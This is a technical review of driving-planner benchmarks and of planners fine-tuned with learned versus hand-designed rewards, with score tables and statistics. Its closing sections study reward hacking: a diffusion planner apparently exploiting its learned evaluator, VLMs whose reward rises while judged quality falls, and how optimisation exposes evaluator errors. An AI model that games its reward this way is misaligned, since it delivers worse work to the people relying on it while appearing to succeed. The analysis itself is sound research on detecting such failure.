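Scoring a good driver is a useful check on any driving test. On Val14, recorded human trajectories scored 93.5 in non-reactive traffic but only 80.3 when Jaeger and colleagues ran them in reactive traffic.

The car followed the same path both times, so its scores for progress, comfort and the speed limit didn't change. The collision score fell from 98.8 to 85.6 and the time-to-collision score from 94.3 to 79.8. The entire 13-point drop occurred because the other vehicles moved differently. A more accurate controller raises the reactive score only to about 82.

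A human driver would score higher than 80.3, because they would respond to the new traffic, which a replayed trajectory can't do. The 80.3 is therefore not an estimate of human ability, and researchers have no human standard in reactive mode. The score shows how quickly IDM traffic departs from the recorded traffic.

The two traffic modes favor different planners. Recorded traffic fits the human driver's path almost perfectly, so it favors planners that stay close to that path and can lower the scores of those that choose a sensible alternative. IDM traffic favors planners that keep to the lane and assume other vehicles will too. A learned evaluator that led the car to drive well but differently from both could lose points in both modes.

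### Traffic from a learned model

Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM vehicles with vehicles controlled by a diffusion model. Their program rates how strongly each vehicle interacts with the ego vehicle, based on distance, relative speed and difference in heading. The diffusion model controls the highest-rated vehicles and updates them ten times a second, while the rest follow log replay.

To check whether this traffic was realistic, the team compared its times to collision with those in the recordings. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the learned traffic scored 0.015 and IDM traffic scored 0.062. The learned vehicles also changed lanes, cut in and edged around each other at junctions, which IDM vehicles can't do.

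The team then tested existing planners in both kinds of reactive traffic. In the table, Diffusion Planner is Zheng and colleagues' planner, and PlanTF is an imitation planner that doesn't use diffusion.

| Planner | Test14-random, IDM traffic | Test14-random, learned traffic | Test14-hard, IDM traffic | Test14-hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
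| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM planner | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Raster planner | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |

On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed leads Diffusion Planner by 6.4 points in IDM traffic and trails it by 8.4 in learned traffic. The planners, starting situations and scoring formula are the same, so the reversal is due to the traffic model alone. On Test14-random, switching from IDM to learned traffic only reduces PDM-Closed's lead, from 8.4 points to 2.2. The traffic model seems to matter most in difficult situations, where a planner has to deal with other drivers.

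The Test14-hard results don't fit very well with the idea that diffusion-based traffic favours diffusion-based planners. Diffusion Planner, which is a diffusion model, gained 6.9 points, while PlanTF gained 13.1 and UrbanDriver gained 6.7, though neither is a diffusion model.

A broader version of the worry is harder to dismiss, because these planners learned to imitate recorded human driving and the traffic model presumably learned from recorded driving too. Each may therefore behave much like the drivers in the other's training data. The recorded human gained even more than PlanTF, which suggests that a car benefits most from learned traffic when it drives like the one in the recording. The raster planner also imitates people but lost a little in learned traffic, perhaps because it drives too poorly for the behaviour of other cars to make much difference.

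This would be an unfair advantage only if real drivers behaved differently from the model. People probably find it easier to share the road with a car that drives like a person. But Peng and colleagues measured the realism of their traffic with Diffusion Planner controlling the ego vehicle, so it is less clear how realistic the traffic is around PDM-Closed, whose driving differs more from the recordings. Repeating the realism test with PDM-Closed as the ego vehicle would help show whether the advantage is unfair, as would testing the planners in traffic from a different kind of learned model.

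Until someone does this, Peng and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against relying on IDM traffic than they are evidence that Diffusion Planner drives better.

### Rare situations

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, yet it scores about 92 on Val14. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, took this as a sign that the test mostly covers basic driving, and built a harder one called interPlan. They started from nuPlan scenes and added obstacles, traffic or a new destination. The result is 80 scenarios, ten of each of these kinds:

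- passing roadworks
- passing an accident
- a pedestrian stepping out at a place such as a bus stop
- edging around a parked vehicle
- overtaking a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane
- changing lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic (ten scenarios each)

The pedestrians start to cross when the ego vehicle approaches, so the planner always has a chance to react. In the lane-change scenarios, some drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while others ignore it until it has fully merged.

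PDM-Closed still came first, but its score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42. Even 42 overstates how well it drove, because it scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios by driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane, and never reached the lane it needed. It scored 9 for overtaking through the oncoming lane, which the double-parked van requires, and 0 at accident sites, where it stopped and waited behind crashed cars.

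Val14 scores were a poor guide to how planners ranked on interPlan. The learned planners GameFormer and DTPP scored 75 and 73 on Val14, but 11 and 25 on interPlan.

Hallgarten and colleagues also looked for hard cases already present in Val14. They picked out the 51 simulations where PDM-Closed scored below 60 and worked out what had gone wrong:

| Cause of the low score | Simulations |
|---|---|
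| Ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared in front of the car | 7 |
| IDM vehicle behaved unsafely, for example by running a red light | 8 |
| Collision with a replayed pedestrian | 6 |
| Collision at a merge, where IDM vehicles ignore the neighbouring lane | 4 |
| Basic planner error, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |

The first three causes account for 28 simulations from which we can learn little about the planner. Each lost 40 to 100 points, so together they lowered the planner's Val14 average by 1.0 to 2.5 points. The simulator probably contributed to the pedestrian and merging collisions as well. None of the 51 was a lane change that required the ego vehicle to negotiate with other drivers.

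This is a serious problem for the fifth premise. A scene evaluator should be most useful where the right decision depends on context, and Val14 has few such cases. Many of its low scores come from faults that no evaluator could fix. A small gain on Val14 is therefore compatible with either a large improvement in context-dependent cases or none.

interPlan isn't a complete answer. With only 80 scenarios, a single failure can cost 1.25 points, and *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) notes that its background traffic still uses IDM. It also needed new hand-written scoring rules. Hallgarten and colleagues gave credit for completed lane changes, set the score to zero for cars that got stuck behind an obstacle, and switched off the wrong-way penalty in the overtaking and accident scenarios.

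Researchers can also look for hard cases automatically. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trains a traffic model to pick one or two vehicles in a scene and drive them to cause trouble for the planner. It then fine-tunes the planner against this traffic and tests it on nuPlan and interPlan.

### How NAVSIM differs

NAVSIM uses a different procedure, in which the planner commits to a single four-second trajectory and the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion. Peng and colleagues list NAVSIM as a closed-loop benchmark with non-reactive traffic, presumably because the simulation moves the car along the planned path before scoring it.

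In nuPlan, each new plan starts from where the earlier ones took the car, so a planner that drifts towards the kerb in the first second has to plan from there in the next. A NAVSIM planner never has to replan from where its own plan led, so small errors can't build up over several cycles as they did in UrbanDriver's right turns. Its plan also can't make another driver slow down or give way.

NAVSIM's shorter test has a practical advantage for planners that use cameras. Recorded images show the road from the position of the human-driven car, so they no longer match the simulated car's view once it moves elsewhere. NAVSIM avoids this by collecting the whole plan at the start. It is useful for testing whether a planner can interpret a scene and plan the next few seconds sensibly, but a high score doesn't establish that the planner can keep driving well.

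### What a one-point lead can show

Papers on nuPlan often rank planners by differences of about one point. On Val14, a one-point difference can come from about eleven drives with a full collision penalty or about ninety that fail only on comfort. Readers need the separate collision and comfort scores to tell the two cases apart.

Chance also affects collision counts, and Li and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how much. They compared two copies of PLUTO that differed only in their random seeds. Both copies collided in 23 of the Val14 simulations, the first alone in 19 others, and the second alone in another 20. The totals, 42 and 43, are almost equal, but a different selection of scenarios could easily have favoured one copy.

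If each of those 39 collisions cost about 95 points, the standard error of the gap between the two copies is:

√39 × 95 / 1,118 ≈ 0.5 points

A one-point lead on Val14 is then about two standard errors, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. On reduced Val14, the same rate of disagreement gives a standard error of about 1.0, so a planner would need a lead of about two points to reach the same threshold. Planners with different designs probably disagree more often than two copies of PLUTO, which would raise the lead needed on both benchmarks.

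This calculation treats each planner as fixed, but training it again would change its score. Li and colleagues' four copies of PLUTO scored between 89.3 and 90.3 in non-reactive traffic and between 79.3 and 81.6 in reactive traffic. Reporting the best copy instead of the average would add 0.6 points to the non-reactive score and 1.5 to the reactive score.

Researchers also choose which of the versions saved during training, called checkpoints, to report. Li and colleagues say that many researchers use Val14 both to pick the best checkpoint and to report its score, because nuPlan's official online test is no longer available. When Li and colleagues instead chose checkpoints on a separate set of scenarios, the Val14 score of one of their four PLUTO copies fell from 89.8 to 88.7.

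A lead of this size can also reverse on another test set. In non-reactive traffic, with neither planner using its rule-based additions, Diffusion Planner beats PLUTO by 1.1 points on Val14 but loses to it by 1.3 on Test14-random.

A one-point lead on the full Val14 set is therefore weak evidence that one trained planner did better than another in one kind of traffic. To show that the planner's method is better, researchers would need to train each planner several times, choose checkpoints on separate data and find the same order on other test sets. On reduced Val14, where Huang and colleagues compared their evaluators, a one-point lead alone is very weak evidence. Larger leads are less likely to be luck, but they can still depend on the traffic, as PDM-Closed's 6.4-point lead over Diffusion Planner did.

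## Learned and hand-designed rewards compared in planning experiments

The fourth premise is that a planner drives better with a learned evaluator than with a hand-designed score. A fair test changes only the score, because any other difference between the planners could also explain the result. Gen-Drive and DriveReward both include such a test, with opposite results.

Huang and colleagues used their evaluator both to select the best of sixteen plans during the drive and to fine-tune the planner.

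### Fine-tuning a diffusion planner with a score

Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded outputs more probable, so the algorithm needs the probability of each output. This is hard to calculate for a finished scene, because many sequences of noise removal can produce the same scene. The probability of a single round's result is much easier to calculate, because the planner computes a mean for the slightly cleaner version of the scene, then draws that version from a bell curve of known width around the mean.

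Denoising diffusion policy optimisation, which researchers had already used on image generators, therefore counts each of the ten rounds as an action. The score arrives only after the last round, when there is a finished scene to judge, and all ten actions share it. Gen-Drive repeats the following steps 1,000 times:

1. The planner generates 32 scenes on each graphics card and keeps every intermediate version.
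2. The evaluator scores the finished scenes.
3. The program subtracts the batch's mean score from each score and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The result, r, is positive for scenes that scored above average and negative for the rest.
4. For each round of noise removal, the program calculates a ratio q. This is the probability of that step under the current planner, divided by its probability under the planner that generated the batch.
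5. The program adjusts the network five times to reduce the loss, and then starts a new batch.

The loss for one round is:

loss = −min(r × q, r × clip(q, 0.99, 1.01)) + 10 × distance from the recorded driving

The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.01 with 1.01 and any ratio below 0.99 with 0.99. For a scene with r = 1.5, raising q from 1.00 to 1.01 lowers the first part of the loss from −1.5 to −1.515, but raising q further doesn't change it. For a scene with r = −1.5, lowering q reduces this part of the loss only until q reaches 0.99. One batch of unreliable scores therefore can't change the planner much, but the changes can add up over a thousand batches because each batch limits the change only relative to the planner's latest version.

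The second part of the loss penalizes the planner for departing from human driving. It measures how far the planner's estimate of the clean scene is from the recorded movements of all 50 road users, whereas the ratio q uses only the ego vehicle's movements. This should make it harder for the planner to get a high score by predicting that other drivers will get out of the way.

The imitation term also makes the results harder to interpret. Fine-tuning used scenarios from outside the base planner's training set, so some of the improvement could come from extra imitation rather than from the rewards. A run with every reward set to zero would have measured how much, but Huang and colleagues don't report one.

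### Gen-Drive's results

Huang and colleagues ran their comparison on reduced Val14 in non-reactive traffic. The table gives the results out of 100.

| Planner | Overall score | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-Drive, one sample | 82.6 | 91.6 | 84.4 |
| Gen-Drive, best of 16 by PDM score | 80.9 | 92.5 | 85.9 |
| Gen-Drive, best of 16 by learned evaluator | 85.1 | 93.7 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuned on PDM score, one sample | 85.5 | 94.6 | 86.6 |
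| Fine-tuned on learned evaluator, one sample | 86.3 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuned on learned evaluator, best of 16 by the same evaluator | 87.5 | 95.7 | 89.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.2 | 97.0 | 92.7 |

When used for selection, the learned evaluator beat the PDM score by 4.3 points. The standard error for two similar planners on these 318 simulations is about one point, so the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain the gap.

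The PDM selector scored lower overall than the planner that took a single sample, even though it had fewer collisions and made more progress. The loss must come from terms that Huang and colleagues don't list separately. Speeding is one candidate, because the PDM score has no speed-limit term. Gen-Drive's samples imitate human driving, and *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports speeding in more than 10% of nuPlan's training scenes. A selector that rewards progress and ignores the speed limit would tend to pick the speeding samples. Switching between very different samples from one second to the next could also have made the ride jerky.

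Hand-designed selection worked much better in PLUTO than in Gen-Drive, so Gen-Drive's learned evaluator may have outperformed a poor version of hand-designed selection.

The two rewards are much closer in the fine-tuning result. Fine-tuning on the learned evaluator gained 3.7 points and fine-tuning on the PDM score gained 2.9, so most of the benefit came with either reward. The 0.8-point difference is less than one standard error. Huang and colleagues report one training run for each reward, and changing the random seed alone can move a planner's score by about as much.

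The learned reward's lead comes entirely from progress. Its progress score was 3.6 points higher, which adds about 1.1 points after weighting. Its collision score was 0.4 points lower, equivalent to about one more drive in 318 receiving a full collision penalty. Progress is already one of the two heaviest terms in the PDM score, so this lead is weak evidence that the evaluator had learned some human value missing from the formula. A labeller that favours "dynamic" plans, as GPT-4o did in the published example, could produce the same pattern.

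Huang and colleagues don't report results for a PDM-tuned planner with best-of-16 selection, so their best version has no counterpart tuned with the hand-designed reward. They also chose the number of fine-tuning steps using the learned-reward planner's scores on this same benchmark, and they don't describe a similar search for the PDM reward.

The fine-tuned planner with one sample beat the original planner selecting from sixteen, and it needed 283 milliseconds per plan instead of 484. But 283 milliseconds is still nearly three times the typical limit for a system like Autoware.

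### Why PDM-Closed still won

PDM-Closed scored 3.7 points higher than the best version of Gen-Drive. Huang and colleagues point out that PDM-Closed is tuned for nuPlan's metrics and say it may adapt poorly to real-world situations.

Similarity to the metrics can't be the whole explanation. Gen-Drive's PDM selector used a similar formula and came last in the table. PDM-Closed also chooses among good candidates, which all follow a lane, respect the speed limit and keep a sensible gap. It also had the better collision score, by about four drives in 318, and avoiding collisions matters outside nuPlan's metrics.

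The evidence on adaptability is mixed. PDM-Closed fell well behind Diffusion Planner on Test14-hard when Peng and colleagues replaced IDM traffic with learned traffic, which supports the reply. But on a 335-scenario version of interPlan, Tang and colleagues report scores of 69.6 for PDM-Closed and 50.1 for Diffusion Planner. Gen-Drive's results come from neither test, so it is unclear whether it adapts better than PDM-Closed.

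### A learned copy against the original formula

*DriveReward* has the cleanest comparison of rewards. It starts with one driving policy, an eight-billion-parameter VLM that has learned to drive by imitation, and fine-tunes it separately with three rewards. The first is the learned model's prediction of the PDM score, and the second is the PDM score itself. The third adds the learned model's scores for command following and legality to the PDM score:

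reward = collisions × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 2 × command following + 2 × legality) / 16

The test was Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Fine-tuned on predicted PDM score | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Fine-tuned on actual PDM score | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
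| Fine-tuned on actual PDM score plus two learned terms | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned copy of the reward formula gave about three-quarters of the improvement that the formula itself gave. That is a good result for a model whose reward training used only real-world nuPlan data, and the copy would be useful wherever engineers lack the exact positions the formula needs. But its training labels came from the formula, so it had little chance of doing better than the formula.

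The last row is more informative about learned judgement. Adding two learned terms to the formula gained another 2.1 points, which suggests that a network can help by covering what the formula leaves out. However, only the legality term uses a VLM's judgement, and the experiment added both terms at once, so either could be responsible for the gain. *DriveReward* also reports only one result per reward.

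Comfort got worse each time the driving score improved. The reward includes comfort, but *DriveReward* notes that nearly every trajectory in its data gets the maximum comfort score. Because this term almost never changes, the planner can learn almost nothing from it.

On NAVSIM, where the PDM score is also the grade, the real formula again beat the copy, by 1.1 points for each of two base models. The separate terms are less flattering to the formula. Here are the results for the larger model:

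| Training | PDM score | Collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.6 | 98.3 | 94.8 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned on predicted PDM score | 86.8 | 98.4 | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuned on actual PDM score | 87.9 | 97.9 | 93.6 | 84.7 |

Training with the real formula led the planner to make more progress but made it slightly less safe, in both the larger and smaller models. Training with the learned copy avoided this trade-off, perhaps because the copy predicts progress poorly and so rewarded faster driving less strongly. Adding the two learned terms to the real formula recovered some of the lost safety, raising the larger model's collision score to 98.1.

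The learned model was less useful for selecting trajectories. Choosing perfectly among four trajectories from a policy called AdaThinkDrive would have raised the PDM score from 90.3 to 93.0, but *DriveReward*'s model reached only 90.5. The trajectories it chose made more progress but scored slightly worse on collisions, staying within the drivable area and time to collision. Reinforcement learning can average out a reward's errors over many examples, but an error during selection can directly lead to a worse trajectory.

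### Preferences used directly

VL-DPO (Xu and colleagues, May 2026) has no separate evaluator, but it requires the probability of a whole trajectory. Its planner builds each trajectory from a sequence of small standard movements, so this probability is the product of the movements' probabilities. A diffusion planner has no equally simple calculation, which is one reason Gen-Drive needs its round-by-round method.

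The two methods also differ in which trajectories they evaluate. Gen-Drive's evaluator scores new scenes throughout fine-tuning, including ones that the original planner would rarely have produced. In VL-DPO, the VLM evaluates only trajectories from the original planner. The planner therefore can't learn to exploit the VLM's errors on new behaviour, but it also gets no feedback on that behaviour.

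Xu and colleagues also tried having the VLM name a manoeuvre, such as a left lane change, and giving that name to the planner as an input. This method scored 8.06 on the human ratings, just below VL-DPO's 8.16, but its trajectories were closer to the raters' favourite, with an average distance of 2.72 metres compared with 2.88 for VL-DPO. It requires the VLM to run while the car is driving, whereas VL-DPO uses the VLM only to prepare the training data.

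VL-DPO's results support using VLM preferences for training, but they provide little evidence for or against the fourth premise. Xu and colleagues tested in open loop on 479 examples, so the planner's actions never affected the situations it faced next. They also didn't train a version on a hand-designed reward.

In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a planner on preferences that come from a hand-designed formula, although researchers associate this training method with human feedback. They take the quarter of the planner's trajectories closest to the human's and score them with a formula that combines similarity to human driving with the terms of the PDM score. Two fixed thresholds determine which trajectories are labelled "desirable" and which "undesirable".

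### Recent planners trained on hand-written rewards

Other teams kept improving planners with hand-written rewards while Gen-Drive's successors worked on learned ones. Plan-R1 first learns to imitate traffic and then uses a hand-written reward to fine-tune the ego vehicle's driving. The reward is zero at any step where the vehicle collides or leaves the road. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort, speed-limit compliance and progress, with weights of 5, 2, 2 and 1.

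Tang and colleagues chose rules over preference data because preferences are expensive to collect and may add new biases, while rules give "consistent and unbiased supervision". The rules are consistent, but it is harder to call them unbiased because their weights are a design choice. Plan-R1 gives progress a tenth of the total weight, while nuPlan gives it nearly a third.

*GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a diffusion planner with a more detailed hand-written reward. The reward penalises closeness to other vehicles, distance from the lane centre, speeding and jerky movement at every step, and gives more weight to crowded or risky scenes.

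*DriveZero* (2026), a September report from Xiaomi EV, the carmaker that also worked on DriveReward, goes furthest. Its planner, DriveRL, starts from random behaviour and never imitates a human. The recordings supply only the starting scenes and the places the car should reach. The reward at each step is:

reward = penalty for a serious failure + bonus for reaching the goal + (product of six quality scores) / 110

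The six scores cover safety, compliance and comfort. Because they are multiplied, high scores on some can't make up for a very low score on another. A serious failure ends the drive. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics cards, which simulated up to 196,608 drives at once.

The table compares these planners without rule-based additions, except for PDM-Closed, which is rule-based. "NR" means non-reactive traffic and "R" means reactive IDM traffic.

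| Planner | Val14 NR | Val14 R | Test14-hard NR | Test14-hard R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation only) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| GRID-Planner | 89.9 | 82.6 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
| Plan-R1 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| DriveRL | 95.2 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |

DriveRL beat PDM-Closed by 2.3 points on Val14 in non-reactive traffic and by nearly 25 on Test14-hard. It also beat the best planner that Jaeger and colleagues trained, which scored 93.9 on Val14. Gen-Drive was evaluated on a different test set, where its best version scored 3.7 points below PDM-Closed. The strongest nuPlan results therefore come from hand-written rewards.

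These results show that a planner can do well on nuPlan without a learned evaluator. They don't show that DriveRL's reward is better than Gen-Drive's evaluator, because the training also differed. DriveRL trained in simulation, where its mistakes affected what happened next, on more than 900,000 starting scenes. Gen-Drive's fine-tuning used 5,000 starting scenes and judged only five-second scenes that the planner itself had generated. Training DriveRL's network with a learned evaluator might produce a better planner or a much worse one.

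DriveRL's lead over the recorded human means less than it seems. nuPlan's standard controller lowers the human's score. Without it, the human scores 96.4 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic, which is higher than DriveRL's score. In reactive traffic, the recording is at a disadvantage because it can't respond to other vehicles.

Other benchmarks give some evidence that DriveRL isn't just tuned to nuPlan. *DriveZero* uses DriveRL's simulated drives to train a second, camera-based planner. With extra simulated training data, this planner scored 57.1 EPDMS on NAVSIM's hard test set, just above PDM-Closed's 56.6. DriveRL scored 55.6, but its extended comfort scores were only 18.2 in the real scenes and 10.9 in the synthetic ones. PDM-Closed also scored poorly on extended comfort, but DriveRL's scores were about half as high in the real scenes and little more than a third as high in the synthetic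 ones. DriveRL's successive plans therefore often differ sharply.

DriveRL can also select among several actions. It samples up to 63 alternatives to its default action, simulates each for five steps and adds up the rewards, then uses a second network to estimate the rewards that would follow. It replaces the default only if an alternative scores clearly higher. This raised the average score over six nuPlan tests from 93.0 to 93.6. The second network is a learned evaluator in a sense, but it was trained to predict a hand-written reward.

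### Small changes to a hand-written reward

The result of comparing learned and hand-designed rewards depends heavily on which hand-designed reward researchers choose and how they use it. Plan-R1 shows this with a change that keeps the planner and the reward formula the same.

Plan-R1 generates four trajectories from the same situation and compares their rewards. The standard algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose four safe trajectories earn 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, mainly because of differences in comfort. The worst is 0.03 below the mean, which the division turns into a normalised reward of −1.3. In another group, three trajectories earn 0.9 and the fourth crashes and earns 0. The crash is 0.675 below the mean, but its normalised reward is −1.7. The algorithm therefore treats a crash as only slightly worse than a less comfortable ride.

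About 80% of the groups contain no safety violation, so these small differences in comfort and progress can dominate training. Tang and colleagues fixed the problem by dividing every group by the same constant. The table shows the effect on Test14-random in non-reactive traffic.

| Training | Overall score | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.6 | 94.8 | 91.6 |
| Fine-tuned, dividing by each group's standard deviation | 88.7 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
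| Fine-tuned, dividing by a constant | 91.2 | 97.3 | 91.9 |

After fine-tuning with the standard method, the overall score was higher, but the car collided more often. The constant raised the collision score by 3.5 points, or about nine drives in 261, and the overall score by 2.6 points. The overall gain is three times the gap between Gen-Drive's learned and PDM rewards.

Gen-Drive also divides rewards by their standard deviation. If each of its batches came from one situation, the division would have removed much of a strength of the PDM score, that it rates a crash far below any ordinary fault. This would have mattered less for the learned evaluator, because its training never fixed how far below other scenes a crash should score. Gen-Drive's PDM reward might have done better with Plan-R1's method, though nobody seems to have tried it.

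Leaving terms out of the reward has even larger effects. Without the progress term, the car became too cautious, and Plan-R1's overall score fell from 91.2 to 80.0 even though its collision score rose slightly. In GRID-Planner, Yang and colleagues kept the training method fixed and changed only the reward. On Val14 in reactive traffic, training with only the safety terms cut the collision rate from 7.8% to 5.6% but lowered the overall score slightly, from 79.9 without reward training to 79.6. The overall score was 73.0 with only the comfort terms and 82.6 with the full reward.

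A reward can also work as intended but barely change the driving. *DriveAnchor* rewards a trajectory for going as long as possible before it hits a stationary obstacle or the edge of the road. On 10,000 of the developers' own scenes, fine-tuning reduced the share of candidate trajectories with such a collision in the first half of the plan from 27.2% to 2.9%. On a sample of nuPlan scenarios, the score of a version trained for that benchmark rose only from 74.3 to 74.7. The same reward raised the score of the public version of Diffusion Planner from 78.5 to 78.8, while further imitation training on the same recordings lowered it to 78.2. Selection probably hides much of the benefit in DriveAnchor's own planner, because it has 3,000 candidates to choose from and rarely has to execute one that hits a kerb.

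## What happens when a planner is optimised too far against its evaluator

Fine-tuning changes the scenes that Gen-Drive's evaluator scores, so an initially accurate evaluator may become unreliable. The best evidence is an experiment in which Huang and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps. To drive, each version of the planner chose among sixteen scenes using the same evaluator that was used to train it. The first row of the table shows the planner before fine-tuning, which also chose among sixteen scenes.

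| Fine-tuning steps | Overall score | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1 | 93.7 | 86.6 |
| 500 | 84.4 | 93.5 | 84.6 |
| 1,000 | 87.5 | 95.7 | 89.9 |
| 1,500 | 84.6 | 93.2 | 84.3 |
| 2,000 | 81.2 | 92.1 | 83.5 |

The fall after 1,000 steps is probably real. At 6.3 points, it is about six times the standard error for two similar planners on this benchmark. The drop in the collision score is equivalent to eleven or twelve more drives in 318 receiving a full collision penalty. Huang and colleagues suggest that the planner "might exploit the reward function and generate unreasonable behaviors".

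The rise before it is harder to trust. Only the 1,000-step version beat the planner without fine-tuning, and the 500-step version did slightly worse. The 1,000-step version also did well when it generated a single scene, so it is probably a better planner, but another training run might peak at a different step or not at all.

Huang and colleagues used nuPlan's score on reduced Val14 both to find the peak and to report their headline result of 87.5. If all four fine-tuned versions were equally good, reporting the highest score would inflate the result by about 0.7 points on average. They also relied on a hand-designed formula, nuPlan's score, to judge when the learned reward had stopped helping.

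### Exploitation or unstable training

A planner's driving score can fall because reinforcement learning on diffusion planners can be unstable, so a falling score doesn't by itself show that the planner exploited the evaluator. *SCORP* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a diffusion planner for groups of cooperating vehicles and addresses two such problems. The algorithm has little to learn from when all the samples in a group earn similar rewards, and its updates can vary wildly from one batch to the next. Some of this instability comes from training in a full closed-loop simulation, which Gen-Drive doesn't do. But Gen-Drive also divides its rewards by their standard deviation, which can turn tiny differences in reward into large updates.

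The planner may also have overfitted to its 5,000 recorded training situations. Its loss includes an imitation term, and training reuses those situations many times over 2,000 steps of five updates each.

The evaluator may have scored the scenes correctly even though the driving got worse, because it scores five seconds but the car executes only the first second before it replans.

Researchers could separate these explanations by saving the planner at each stage and having each version generate scenes from a fixed set of starting situations outside the training data. They would record the evaluator's average score for each version and ask people to compare its scenes with the original planner's. The set has to stay the same because the evaluator's scores aren't comparable between situations.

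| Evaluator's score | People's view of the new scenes | Driving in simulation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Worse | Worse | The planner exploits the evaluator |
| Rises | Better | Worse | Good five-second plans drive badly when the car keeps replanning |
| Falls | Worse | Worse | Unstable training |
| Rises only in the training situations | Worse | Worse | Overfitting to those situations |

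Huang and colleagues report only the driving results, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this kind of measurement for VLMs that answer questions about images. Yao, Wang and colleagues trained the models on automatic rewards and had a much larger VLM judge the answers. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the judged quality fell. They call this a scissor curve because the two lines cross like blades.

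To find out whether training had created the bad answers or only failed to remove them, they also calculated two rates. The first is the share of all the trained model's answers that the judge classed as exploiting the reward. The second is the same share among answers that earned more reward than the original model's. If the second rate is higher, for example 50% against 40%, the gains in reward are concentrated in the bad answers. This was the case in several of their experiments. The same test for driving would need only pairs of scenes from the same starting situation, one from before fine-tuning and one from after.

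The same measurements would make early stopping more reliable. *EasyTune* (2026), which fine-tunes a diffusion model that generates human movement, recommends stopping soon after the reward levels off, at a point chosen on a validation set. Gen-Drive could choose its stopping point from human comparisons on separate scenarios and use reduced Val14 only for the final result. The evaluator's own score can't show when to stop, because it would keep rising while the planner exploited the evaluator.

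### How optimisation exposes an evaluator's errors

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, attributes over-optimisation to training that pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. Gen-Drive's evaluator learned from at most 160,000 plans, up to 32 in each of 5,000 situations. Fine-tuning generates 32 scenes on each of eight graphics cards at every step, so by step 1,000 the evaluator has scored 256,000 new scenes from a planner that keeps changing.

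Ordinary random errors would not make the driving worse. Suppose a plan's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both following bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The expected quality of a plan that scores x above average is then:

x × 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8x

The highest score among sixteen plans is about 1.97 above average, and the expected quality of that plan is 1.58 above average. With a perfect evaluator, the chosen plan's expected quality would be 1.77 above average. The evaluator's errors therefore lose about a tenth of the benefit, but plans with higher scores are still better on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) concludes from this argument that when quality falls as the score rises, the errors must be of a different kind.

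Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans from the original planner is a strange swerve that the evaluator rates above everything else. Best-of-16 selection picks the swerve whenever it appears among the candidates, which is 1.6% of the time. In a fifteen-second drive with a new choice every second, the chance of at least one swerve rises from 1.5% without selection to 21% with it, assuming each set of candidates is independent.

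Selection can make the swerve at most sixteen times as likely on any one choice, whereas fine-tuning has no such limit.

### How far selection can move a planner

Researchers measure the change in a planner's behaviour with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new planner's outputs, measured in nats. It is 0 if the old and new planners behave identically.

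For best-of-N selection, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Rank all possible plans by score, and let u be the share of the original planner's plans that score below a given plan. A single random plan is equally likely to fall anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1.
2. The best of N plans has a density of N × u^(N−1), because any of the N could be the best and the other N − 1 must all score lower. This is also the ratio of new to old probability.
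3. The average of its logarithm is ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u), and the average of ln u over the selected plans is −1/N.
4. The divergence is therefore ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For sixteen plans this gives 2.773 − 0.938 ≈ 1.84 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. The true value is lower if candidates can be identical, since choosing among copies changes nothing.

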